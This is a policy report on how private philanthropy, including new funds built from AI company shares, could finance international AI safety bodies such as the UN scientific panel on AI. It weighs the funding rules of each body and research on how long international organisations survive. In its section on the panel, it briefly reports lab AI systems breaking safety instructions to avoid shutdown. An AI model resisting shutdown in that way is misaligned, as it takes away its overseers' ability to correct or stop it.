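# Philanthropic gifts to international bodies and what they imply for funding AI safety governance

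## How international bodies are paid for and where private gifts come in

An international body is an organisation, panel or fund that works across many countries and either belongs to governments or exists to serve them. Examples include the United Nations (UN), the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments supply most of the money, but private donors have contributed for more than a century. John D. Rockefeller Jr. paid for the land in Manhattan where the UN has its headquarters, and the media owner Ted Turner pledged $1 billion to UN causes in 1997. Many private gifts pay for a single project, such as a vaccination drive, while institution-building gifts are meant to create, house, enlarge or sustain the body itself.

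Shares in AI companies have recently created some of the world's largest charitable holdings. The owners of these holdings could use part of them to build international institutions for AI safety. Whether they should depends a good deal on how such institutions work and what private money has done for them before.

### How a body comes to exist

States can found an international body by treaty. Diplomats negotiate a text, governments sign it, and each government then ratifies it under its own law, usually with a vote in parliament. The treaty takes effect once a set number of states have ratified it. WHO's founders signed its constitution in July 1946, and it came into force in April 1948, which is fairly quick for a treaty. Although the process takes time, a treaty is legally binding, so it can oblige its members to pay, to report and sometimes to admit inspectors, as the Chemical Weapons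 Convention does.

An existing organisation can also create a body by passing a resolution. The UN General Assembly set up the children's fund UNICEF this way in 1946, and its scientific panel on AI in 2025. Parliaments don't have to ratify the resolution, and the new body can use its parent's legal standing, offices and staff. However, an Assembly resolution generally cannot place new legal duties on states outside the UN's own budget and internal affairs, so a panel founded this way can publish a report on AI risks but cannot oblige governments to consider it.

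Finally, private people can incorporate a body under the law of a single country, as a foundation, an association or a company. In 1863, five citizens of Geneva founded what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, which is still an association under Swiss law. Incorporation can take as little as a few weeks and doesn't need a government's vote, so it is the one route a donor can take alone. But a newly incorporated body has no authority over anyone. The Red Cross got its right to visit prisoners of war from treaties that states made decades later.

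### Where the money comes from

Most treaty organisations charge each member state an assessed contribution, a share of the budget that it must pay. The UN sets these shares using a scale based mainly on national income. The General Assembly approved a regular budget of about $3.45 billion for 2026. The United States' share is 22%, or roughly $760 million, and China's is about 20%, or $690 million. The poorest members owe the minimum of 0.001%, or less than $35,000.

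UN members are required to pay dues, but they owed more than $1.5 billion in unpaid dues at the end of 2025. Under the UN Charter, a state loses its vote in the General Assembly only once its arrears reach two full years of contributions.

All other funding comes from voluntary contributions, which states, foundations, companies or people choose to give. Private gifts always fall into this category, and some organisations get most of their money this way. Assessed contributions supplied less than a fifth of WHO's money for years, until its members began to raise them. In May 2025 the members agreed on another 20% rise, along with a base budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027. They had first planned for $5.3 billion, before the United States, the largest payer, announced that it would leave.

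Voluntary contributions differ in how freely the organisation can spend them. Core money goes into the general budget, and the organisation spends it on whatever its members have agreed to do. Earmarked money may go only to purposes the donor has named, such as a disease, a country or a particular report. Donors like earmarking because they can see what their money funded. The secretariat, the permanent staff who run the body, tends to like it less, because an organisation can have plenty of project money and still be unable to pay its lawyers.

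Earmarked money is usually held in a trust fund, a separate account that an international body runs for voluntary contributions with a stated purpose. Typically, the donor and the organisation sign an agreement that sets out the purpose, the payment dates and the reports due. The donor pays into the account, and the secretariat spends the money under the organisation's own rules on hiring and purchasing and sends the donor financial statements at the end of each period. The organisation also charges for overheads. The UN's standard rate is 13% of what the fund spends on the work itself, so a gift of $10 million pays for about $8.85 million of work and $1.15 million of administration.

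Some trust funds have a single donor, while others pool money from many. The institution that holds the money may not be the one that decides how to spend it, and the one that decides matters more to a donor. For example, the World Bank holds money for the Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, but the Global Fund's own board decides how to spend it.

### What private money can and cannot do

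The most obvious advantage of private gifts is speed. A government programme normally needs a budget line, a legislature's approval and the start of a fiscal year, whereas a foundation's board can approve a grant at its next meeting. Private donors can also take more risks, because a foundation can write off a grant to a new panel that produces nothing useful, while a minister who funded the same panel must answer to auditors and the opposition.

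Governments often attach conditions to their money too, but a state that makes its dues depend on how other states behave is withholding money it already owes. Because a private donor has no such obligation, it can openly make a gift conditional on governments doing something first. The most common form is a matched pledge, which takes effect only if others give a stated sum.

A private gift cannot bind a state, because states take on legal duties only by consenting to them. Nor can it give anyone a right to enter a laboratory. International inspectors can enter a chemical plant because the government of that country ratified a convention allowing it, whereas an evaluator with foundation money can enter an AI company because the company agreed, and the company may later change its mind. Money also cannot confer a mandate, meaning the recognised authority to speak or act on governments' behalf.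 If a donor hired every scientist on a UN panel, the donor's group would still lack that authority.

Private gifts are most effective before governments have decided what to do, and afterwards in the gaps governments leave. In between, governments have to act, and a donor who depends on them to do so takes a political risk that even a well-written grant agreement doesn't remove.

### Why the question has come up for AI

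A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, but people nearly everywhere use it. Anyone with a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and suitable computers can run it in another country. If such a model helped someone make a pathogen, the outbreak would spread beyond the country whose regulators had failed to prevent it. A government that imposes strict rules alone also has reason to fear that its firms will lose ground to foreign competitors.

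There are so few AI developers, in so few countries, that the rules that matter most may be those made in Washington and Beijing. An international body could still help, because each government needs to know whether the other is keeping its word. States have given international bodies this job before, for instance with nuclear and chemical weapons.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund on October 18, 2026. The fund will start with 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve, and the board may then add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) put the initial stake at $100 billion if the company is worth $2 trillion when it goes public.

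The steps make the fund grow faster than the company. If, for illustration, $2 trillion were also the baseline, a rise to $3 trillion would let the board raise the stake from 5% to 7%. The holding would then grow from $100 billion to $210 billion, more than doubling while the company grew by half. A fall in the share price would shrink the holding just as directly. Someone would also have to sell shares before a secretariat could use the gift to pay salaries.

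The fund is also only part of what people at Anthropic have promised. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the company has matched donations by early staff at three to one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that, by the company's count, these pledges and the new fund together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public benefit. About three quarters of the promised shares are therefore outside the fund, and much of the giving will depend on individual donors and their advisers.

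Anthropic mentions using the fund for large donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to specific populations and help for workers displaced by AI, a problem to which it has already committed $200 million. It intends to keep its safety research inside the company. The fund will be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, which chose this form because it allows different kinds of giving. Anthropic rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. A grant to an international secretariat would probably be allowed, but paying people to campaign for a treaty might not be.

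The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It owns 26% of the company and can appoint its board. At the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That made it the largest charity in the United States by assets. It gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held.

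Giving has since sped up. In March 2026 the Foundation's chair wrote that it "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the following year (Taylor, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, 2026). This is a forecast, though people often describe it as a pledge. Taylor listed life sciences, jobs and the economy, "AI resilience" and community programmes, and counted some of the money towards an earlier commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience. By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants within eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to a New York Times report relayed by 凤凰网 (*OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026). In August the OpenAI Foundation had called its team "still small" and was hiring for more than 20 roles, including a head of grant operations.

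*A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming. Are You Ready?* (Vota, 2026) calculates that three AI funds would give about $17 billion a year if they paid out 5% of their assets. That is nearly five times the UN's regular budget. The figure is hypothetical, and the OpenAI Foundation's approvals so far amount to about 0.6% of its end-2025 holdings. Still, a sum large enough to transform a small international secretariat would be a tiny fraction of what these funds hold.

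### Whether any of it has gone to international bodies

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced $60 million for six organisations to bring weather and crop disease forecasts to small farmers. One of the six is the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center, an international research centre based in Mexico, which will use its share to forecast wheat disease (OpenAI Foundation, *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers*, 2026). Neither the OpenAI Foundation nor Anthropic's public benefit fund is known to have committed money to an international body for AI safety. In late October the Anthropic fund had not yet settled its recipients or its governance, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026).

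The Foundation's other large announcements concern science and local services. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million going to nonprofits and universities for health datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists $50 million for 163 community organisations in the United States. Still, the Foundation's stated purposes would allow an international safety gift. Under the heading of model safety, Taylor promised support for independent testing and stronger industry standards, and an international body could do both kinds of work.

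AI companies have sometimes directed their support for public safety work to national bodies. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that the British government is putting £100 million into a laboratory for AI and biosecurity, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million. The companies' contribution consists of credits and access to their models, which are useful to a laboratory but can't be used to pay rent or salaries.

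A gift from these sources to an international safety body would also be awkward in a way that a gift for wheat is not, because the body's work would concern the companies whose shares paid for it. Anthropic owns its fund outright, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth rises and falls with OpenAI. The Trump White House has also sharply criticised effective altruism, the movement for directing money to wherever it does the most good, and Olson notes that Anthropic's founders have close ties to the movement. Governments may hesitate to accept money from a donor that the United States government dislikes.

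### The decisions a donor faces

Someone planning a gift of this kind has to settle several things, and the order matters because each answer narrows the next.

1. Which international bodies working on AI can take private money at all.
2. What would count as success, and how often comparable gifts have achieved it.
3. What form the gift should take. A donor can give to an organisation that already exists, make a pledge that waits on government money or votes, found a new body and pass it to governments, or pay for treaty talks and for carrying treaties out. Bodies that deal with risks from other new technologies offer the closest comparisons.
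4. What terms would let the body accept the money while keeping the donor's influence within limits.
5. How much to give, and over how many years.

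## Finding the international AI bodies that can take a gift

Several international bodies that work on AI can accept private money, but most of them don't work mainly on AI safety. AI safety means preventing serious harm from advanced systems, whether people misuse them or the systems escape human control. Much of the UN's AI work is capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries get the skills, data and computing power to use AI and develop their own. A donor who wants to pay for safety can easily end up paying for capacity-building, because the same organisations handle both.

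| Body | What it does | Is that AI safety? | Can it take private money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Reviews research on AI every year | Partly | Yes |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Brings governments and others together every year | Partly | Yes |
| Global Fund for AI (a proposal) | Would build AI capacity in poorer countries | No | It would, once it exists |
| UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | Coordinates the UN's digital policy | Partly | Yes |
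| UN Institute for Disarmament Research | Studies arms control, including military AI | For military uses | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report | Reviews research on the risks of general-purpose AI | Yes | Only by agreement with the British government |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Brings Chinese and Western scientists together | Yes | Yes |
| Current AI | Funds open data and tools | Mostly not | Yes |

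Other ideas, such as the proposed Interim International AI Institution, are still on paper.

### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to give every government the same scientific account of the technology. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Each year they review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and they can also issue shorter briefs on subjects they choose. They don't test models, and their mandate doesn't let them tell governments what to do.

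The Assembly gave the panel no budget of its own. The funding terms, quoted in CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, require the Secretary-General to find staff "within existing resources" and let states and other stakeholders help through voluntary contributions "that are made public". That wording rules out anonymous gifts but not gifts from private donors. The United Nations (2025) had expressly invited money from foundations and companies in a draft from July 2025.

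At least one private donor has already supported the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In its preliminary report (2026), the panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropy of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, and says it could not have done its job without them. But as Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* points out, the panel's report gives no amounts or conditions and doesn't separate cash from help in kind. The published record doesn't show whether $1 million would be a small part of the panel's income or most of it, so a donor would need to see the budget before choosing a sum.

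The same report lists 21 staff, nine of whom are rapporteurs who work for other parts of the UN, such as its education and telecommunications agencies. Three editors come from the UN's university and answer to the panel on what the text says. Two people handle both fundraising and logistics. Because the core staff is small and much of its help is borrowed, a gift that paid for a few full-time scientific staff could make a noticeable difference.

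The panel works quickly. Within three months of first meeting in March 2026, it had held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, and had written its preliminary report. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says the UN's climate panel takes six to seven years over each assessment. Oweke adds that the long cycles allow extensive outside review, more than a yearly report can.

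Some of the July report is directly about safety. The panel warns that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. But the report has findings on farming, schools, jobs, energy, human rights and children as well.

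The balance may not change soon. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists the next briefs as AI and the environment, child safety, and how well existing governance instruments work. None of these is mainly about loss of control or AI-assisted weapons. Because the panel picks its own subjects, a donor could offer to pay for staff to work on a safety brief but couldn't commission the brief itself. Donors with AI wealth can expect extra scrutiny, since *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) has already reported links between the panel and funders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

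### The Global Dialogue and the Advisory Body

Resolution 79/325 also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual two-day meeting where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss AI policy and the panel presents its findings. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes it as a "non-negotiating format", so delegates exchange views and don't draft treaties. Like the panel, the Dialogue received no new money from the UN's regular budget and relies on voluntary contributions and existing staff.

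The first session took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. More than 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is awkward for a donor focused on safety, who can help pay for the meeting but has no say over what governments want to discuss there. Still, "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" was one of the four themes, so a donor would not have to push for safety to be on the agenda.

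The clearest need is travel money. In November 2026 Zambia abstained from a UN vote on AI because nobody had secured the funds for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The founding resolution invites donors to help with travel. Such a gift would be cheap and hard to object to, and it would make the Dialogue more representative, but it would affect the risks from frontier AI only very indirectly.

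The Dialogue will hold its second session in New York in May 2027 and has no mandate for a third. During its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, the General Assembly can decide whether to continue the Dialogue and the panel. The current panel members' terms end in February 2029. A donor who signs a five-year grant now therefore has to agree with the UN on what happens to unspent money if states let either body lapse.

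The panel and the Dialogue were among the main recommendations of an earlier group, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up in 2023. That group also depended on voluntary contributions, but it can't take a gift now because its work ended in September 2024 with its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. Governments endorsed both ideas that month in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy. Although the advisory group had no formal power, the General Assembly created the two bodies only 11 months later. Both were cheap, and neither obliged governments to do anything.

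### The proposed Global Fund for AI

The Advisory Body also recommended a global fund for AI, which would cost far more. The UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (July 2025) outlines a fund that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion, mainly in voluntary contributions from governments and philanthropies. The upper figure is less than 2% of what the OpenAI Foundation held at the end of 2025.

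The money would go first to the countries the proposal classifies as "AI nascent". These typically have unreliable electricity and internet connections, hardly any computing power, few specialists and no national AI strategy. Over two to four years, the fund would pay for a basic level of skills, computing, data and models in each, so that the country could run its first projects and later borrow from development banks. The fund would be temporary, with benchmarks and a plan for closing it.

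A steering committee of donors, UN organisations and others, including representatives of the countries receiving money, would guide the fund's decisions. A large donor could therefore expect a seat on this committee, though it can't have one on the scientific panel. Independent experts would assess the projects. The fund would publish its contributions and decisions but report its spending only in total, so a donor might struggle to show what its own money had paid for.

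Under the proposal, big technology platforms could also donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion of these transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower. Because the scheme would be voluntary, any company could leave it when profits fell.

The fund was still a proposal in February 2026, when Guterres (2026) argued for it again in *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will decide how hard to push for it. Before planning around the fund, a donor should find out whether the UN has opened an account for it and which governments have signed a commitment rather than just welcomed the idea.

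The UN Secretary-General does link the fund to governance, arguing that officials who understand AI can write better laws and take a fuller part in international talks. That is plausible, but a country without a steady power supply isn't going to train a frontier model, and its regulators have little influence over the companies that do. Most of a safety donor's gift would pay for something other than safety. The fund may well be a good development project, and donors should compare it with other development projects.

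### Smaller recipients

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opened in January 2025, replacing the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy. It coordinates the panel's secretariat and supplies the staff who raise its money, so in practice a donor to the panel will deal with this office. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes UN agencies competing for shrinking donations and lobbying governments for larger mandates. Oweke also says that governments preferred to draw the panel's secretariat from several agencies rather than hand it to the digital office. A large gift to the office itself could look like taking a side in that contest, while one earmarked for the panel would carry less of that risk.

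The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), in Geneva, has studied arms control since 1980. It gets nearly all its income from voluntary contributions and has worked with companies, including Microsoft, on a series of expert meetings about AI and security. Its AI research deals with military questions, such as autonomous weapons and the use of AI in command decisions, and much less with whether a company can control the model it is about to release. It is an obvious candidate for a donor worried about AI in war, and it has an established name among diplomats.

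The International AI Safety Report is the official effort most closely concerned with AI safety. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit in Britain, and more than 30 of them nominated experts to advise on it. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who also co-chairs the UN panel, leads the writing. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Both concentrate on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well the safeguards work.

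There is weak evidence that the report has influenced policy. At a July 2026 meeting of AI policy specialists, participants said that its three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law, according to a summary by Tanner and colleagues that does not name the speakers. But Chinese officials might have arrived at similar categories by themselves. The British government pays for the report and houses its secretariat, so a donor would have to reach an agreement with that government. The donor should ask whether more money would improve the report or only replace government funding.

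The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a private effort run by a nonprofit, the Safe AI Forum. Since 2023 they have brought senior scientists from China and the West together to agree on joint statements. In Beijing in March 2024 the participants proposed "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September they called for states, philanthropists and companies to finance international funds for independent research on AI safety and on ways to verify that others are keeping agreements.

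A foundation can support these meetings with an ordinary grant. The meetings also reach Chinese scientists while official talks are difficult, though the resulting statements matter only if officials in Washington and Beijing take up the ideas.

Current AI has attracted much larger sums. It started at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with $400 million in commitments and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. Its backers include the French government, the Ford, MacArthur and McGovern foundations, Google and Salesforce. So governments, foundations and AI companies will fund the same international body, which is encouraging for anyone planning another. But their money is for "public interest AI", which covers open datasets, open-source tools and ways to hold AI systems to account. Only the last overlaps much with safety.

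The name of the AI for Good Global Commission can also mislead. The UN's telecommunications agency launched the commission in July 2026, and it has about 44 members, including presidents, UN officials and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. Tanner and colleagues report that its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China once cooperated on AI at the UN. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States led and China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on access to AI. Neither resolution was binding, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* reports that both passed by consensus. Resolution 79/325, which created the panel, also passed without a vote in August 2025, although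 the United States could have demanded one.

Six months later, the United States did demand a vote, on the appointment of the panel's members. The Assembly approved them on February 12, 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favour. Ukraine, which abstained, supported the panel but objected to its Russian member.

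The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. In the same debate, China asked the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". Neither country asked for a UN body that puts frontier safety first. Washington would rather the UN left AI alone, while Beijing wants the UN involved, but mostly in helping countries to develop and use AI.

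The United States has not withdrawn altogether. Two American and two Chinese scientists sit on the panel, and a White House adviser spoke at the Dialogue in Geneva about adoption and economic growth. But Tanner and colleagues describe American participation as working-level. Several people at the July meeting thought any international forum would make more progress with American engagement, and they expected little of substance from the UN unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems.

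A later vote was much closer. In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, where every member state has a vote, approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes reports reservations about the draft rather than a collapse in support for the panel. The European Union complained that the text was an attempt to influence a separate UN process in advance, Canada called its own objections mainly procedural, and Mexico voted yes while asking others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given. The vote shows that governments that back the panel can still split over who gets to write the UN's texts on AI.

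At the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

China and the United States are each building their own international group. China's is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. By July 2026, 29 countries had signed up to it, none of them Western. The United States leads Pax Silica, a partnership with 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Neither is well suited to a safety gift, since China's organization offers help with developing AI and Pax Silica is about supply chains. A private donor to either would also be taking a side in the rivalry between the two countries.

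American opposition is a greater problem for the UN bodies' access to information than for their funding. The panel has no line in the regular budget for Washington to cut, and a few voluntary donors can keep it going. But it has no right to see anything that American companies or the US government prefer to keep private, and a gift can't change that. A donor whose fortune consists of shares in one of those companies would also be financing a body that the company's own government has voted against.

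## Setting a test for success and learning the usual odds

Most of the bodies that could take an AI safety gift produce reports, meetings or advice. They could do this well without changing anything an AI company does, so a donor should decide what counts as success before signing an agreement. Separating five levels of success helps, because a gift can reach one without reaching the next.

| Level | What has to happen | What would show it |
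|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The body takes the money | A signed agreement and a payment |
| Operation | The body hires people and does its work | Staff lists, minutes, accounts |
| Output | It produces what its founders wanted from it | Published reports, completed inspections, grants paid |
| Governance outcome | Governments or firms change their rules or conduct | New laws or company policies, and signs that people follow them |
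| Lower risk | The harm becomes less likely or less severe | Fewer accidents or attacks; for a catastrophe that has never happened, only indirect signs |

A hypothetical foundation gives $30 million over five years to an international office that writes safety tests for frontier models. The office signs the agreement, hires 25 engineers and publishes its tests on time, including a good one for whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Scientists praise the work. But no government requires the tests, and AI companies keep using their own. The gift has paid for a working office and sound tests but has produced no governance outcome. The foundation's annual report could describe all this accurately and still leave most readers thinking the gift had succeeded.

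Money can buy acceptance, operation and output fairly directly, but a governance outcome depends on people the donor doesn't pay. Even if that outcome is achieved, the risk may not fall. For example, if governments required the tests, a company might train its models to pass them without making the models any safer.

A body's general reputation is a poor guide to whether a gift will succeed, because the performance of international organisations varies substantially over time and from task to task (Gutner and Thompson, 2010, *The politics of IO performance*). A donor should therefore judge the particular work the gift pays for.

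### What would have happened without the gift

Suppose two governments adopt the office's tests. How much credit the foundation deserves depends on what would have happened without the gift.

Donors tend to pick causes that are already making progress. A careful foundation looks for officials who want to act, a draft law that is nearly ready or a scandal that has caught the public's attention. These are good reasons to expect success even without the foundation's help. Scholars have the same trouble working out how international organisations affect their members. As Gray notes in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), some argue that states mostly join organisations whose rules they would have followed anyway.

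Governments may also reduce their own contributions when donors give. If a foundation gives a body $10 million and a finance ministry then cuts its contribution by $7 million, the body's accounts will still show a $10 million gift, but the body will be only $3 million better off. The other $7 million has in effect gone to the ministry, which may spend it on something unrelated, such as roads.

Sometimes a gift only speeds up a rule that would have come anyway. If the rule takes effect in 2028 instead of 2030, the donor can fairly take credit for two years of it, but will be tempted to claim more. Those two years could still be worth a great deal because AI changes so quickly.

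A researcher can trace the decision through minutes, drafts, budgets, letters and interviews to work out who decided what and when. A draft regulation that copies the office's tests word for word is good evidence of influence, but similar tests probably aren't if the ministry had settled on them a year before the office opened. But officials don't write everything down, and many papers stay closed for decades. People interviewed also have reasons to overstate the grant's effect, since the grantee wants another grant and the official may too. Even with a complete record, the researcher still has to judge what would have happened without the grant.

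Another approach is to compare countries or bodies that received support with similar ones that did not, ideally using data from before and after the gift. Suppose the foundation pays for advisers in 20 countries, two of which already require safety tests. Three years later, ten do. Based on a simple before-and-after comparison, the advisers would appear to have produced eight new laws. But if the number also rose from two to seven in 20 similar countries without advisers, five of the eight would probably have passed anyway, leaving three attributable to the advisers.

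Even three could be wrong, because the countries that asked for advisers may have been keener on regulation from the start, which would make the advisers look better than they were. Or the other 20 may have copied their neighbours' new laws, which would make the advisers look worse. The comparison also needs baseline figures, which somebody must collect before the money arrives.

Comparison works badly for evaluating a single global body. There is only one UN scientific panel on AI, and evaluators can't observe what would have happened without it, so they rely mostly on documents. A donor can help them by writing down, before the first payment, which government decisions would count as success, by what date, and how likely those decisions seem without the gift. It also helps to know how similar bodies have usually fared, because donors tend to hear about the famous survivors and few people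 write about the organisations that closed.

### How long international bodies last

In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) listed 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, drawn mainly from a standard academic database, and checked which still existed in 2015. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. An organisation counted as dead if its members had dissolved, merged or replaced it, or if it had done nothing visible for ten years. By this measure 218 (39%) had died, at an average age of 23.

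The 39% figure makes these organisations look more fragile than they are. In 101 of the 218 cases, another organisation took over or absorbed the one that ended, as when the UN replaced the League of Nations. Only 110, about a fifth of the 561, dissolved, expired or faded away without formally passing on their work. That fifth is the better figure for a donor who cares more about the work than about the organisation itself.

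Only forty-seven organisations, or about one in twelve, died within ten years of their founding. Most treaty organisations would therefore still be open at the end of a ten-year grant anyway, so survival is weak evidence that the gift helped.

These odds don't apply neatly to AI, because none of the AI bodies now open to a safety gift would have qualified for the list. Some are private, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left out bodies created by other organisations, such as the UN's AI panel. An earlier study cited by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that bodies created this way ceased to exist at a significantly higher rate than others between 1981 and 1992. One in twelve is therefore probably too optimistic for the panel, whose future the General Assembly can reconsider as soon as 2027.

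Survival also depends on the subject an organisation deals with. At any given age, technical and scientific organisations were about 40% less likely to die than economic ones. Security organisations were about 80% more likely than economic ones to end without a successor. The First World War shows the same split, although the numbers are small. Seventeen of the 19 technical organisations survived it, while both security organisations died.

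An AI safety body could fall on either side of this divide. The technical organisations that lasted longest, such as the Universal Postal Union, were useful to everyone and threatened nobody. Testing models sounds like technical work too, but so does making railway carriages compatible, which European states founded a conference to do in 1882. France and Germany competed to control that conference because armies moved by rail. It was deadlocked after 1914 and dissolved in 1938. Governments that see frontier AI as a military asset may treat a testing body more like the railway conference than the postal union.

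### Which designs last

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied whether an organisation's design affects its chances of survival. They chose 150 of the 534 organisations in a newer version of the same database, sampling at random in proportion to the number in each subject and region, and made sure to include a few very prominent bodies, such as the UN and NATO. By the end of 2014, 36 of the 150 had ended outright, 16 had been replaced and 9 had become part of another organisation.

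The size of the secretariat mattered most. With other factors held constant, organisations with more than 50 permanent staff were between 77% and 89% less likely to die outright at any given age, depending on the period covered. Treaty clauses meant to help an organisation adapt, such as procedures for amendment and withdrawal, made no measurable difference.

Only four large organisations in the sample closed. The League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission and the Soviet bloc's economic council ended because of the Second World War, German rearmament and the end of the Cold War, respectively. The fourth case is the most relevant to anyone planning an AI body. The Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, which dealt with computing, closed because its field was changing rapidly and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, was competing with it.

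Debre and Dijkstra accept that organisations may be strong because major powers have invested in them. In that case, a large staff is a sign of government support, and a donor who pays to take an organisation past 50 staff doesn't gain that support.

They also had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps were among those that failed. They classed the others as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable secretariat. Since people write less about organisations that fail, this could exaggerate the link between small staffs and failure. However, they checked older yearbooks and found that few organisations had moved between the small and large groups over their lives.

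The UN's AI panel has a small and partly borrowed staff, well below the staffing threshold. A donor could pay for enough people to cross it, but it is far from clear that the panel would then be as safe as an organisation whose members had chosen to employ that many.

Debre and Dijkstra also argue that the headline death rates are misleading because large organisations rarely die. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies 21 major organisations that have died since 1815, a considerably lower rate than for minor ones. Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, find that some kinds of withdrawal speed an organisation's death, but that when a region's dominant state leaves, the shock can also lead to reform or bring countries back. American hostility would therefore not necessarily end a UN body.

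### How many do their job

An organisation can keep its office, its staff and its annual meeting for decades while achieving very little. Gray calls such organisations zombies and set out to count them among 70 economic organisations active at some point between 1948 and 2013. All 70 had a secretariat and aimed for at least free trade among their members.

Gray estimated how much each group of countries could be expected to trade, using a standard formula based on the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a shared language or border. Gray then subtracted this estimate from actual trade to give each organisation a score. An organisation counted as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its score was zero or higher. If it was active but its members traded less than predicted, it was a zombie, and if it was inactive, it was dead.

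About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. These shares seem to pool all the years, so a single organisation could count as alive in one year and as a zombie in another. That is also why the 10% is much lower than Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 39%, which counts every organisation that had ever died. Roughly four in ten of those that were not dead were zombies, and a simple count of survivors would have included them all.

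Trade is a blunt measure of what an organisation does. Neighbouring countries may trade a lot for reasons unrelated to their secretariat, and a secretariat may do good work in areas other than trade. The Economic Community of West African States never achieved much on trade, but it built what is widely regarded as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. Still, Gray's scores agree closely with three other sets of ratings of similar organisations, so they probably aren't far off.

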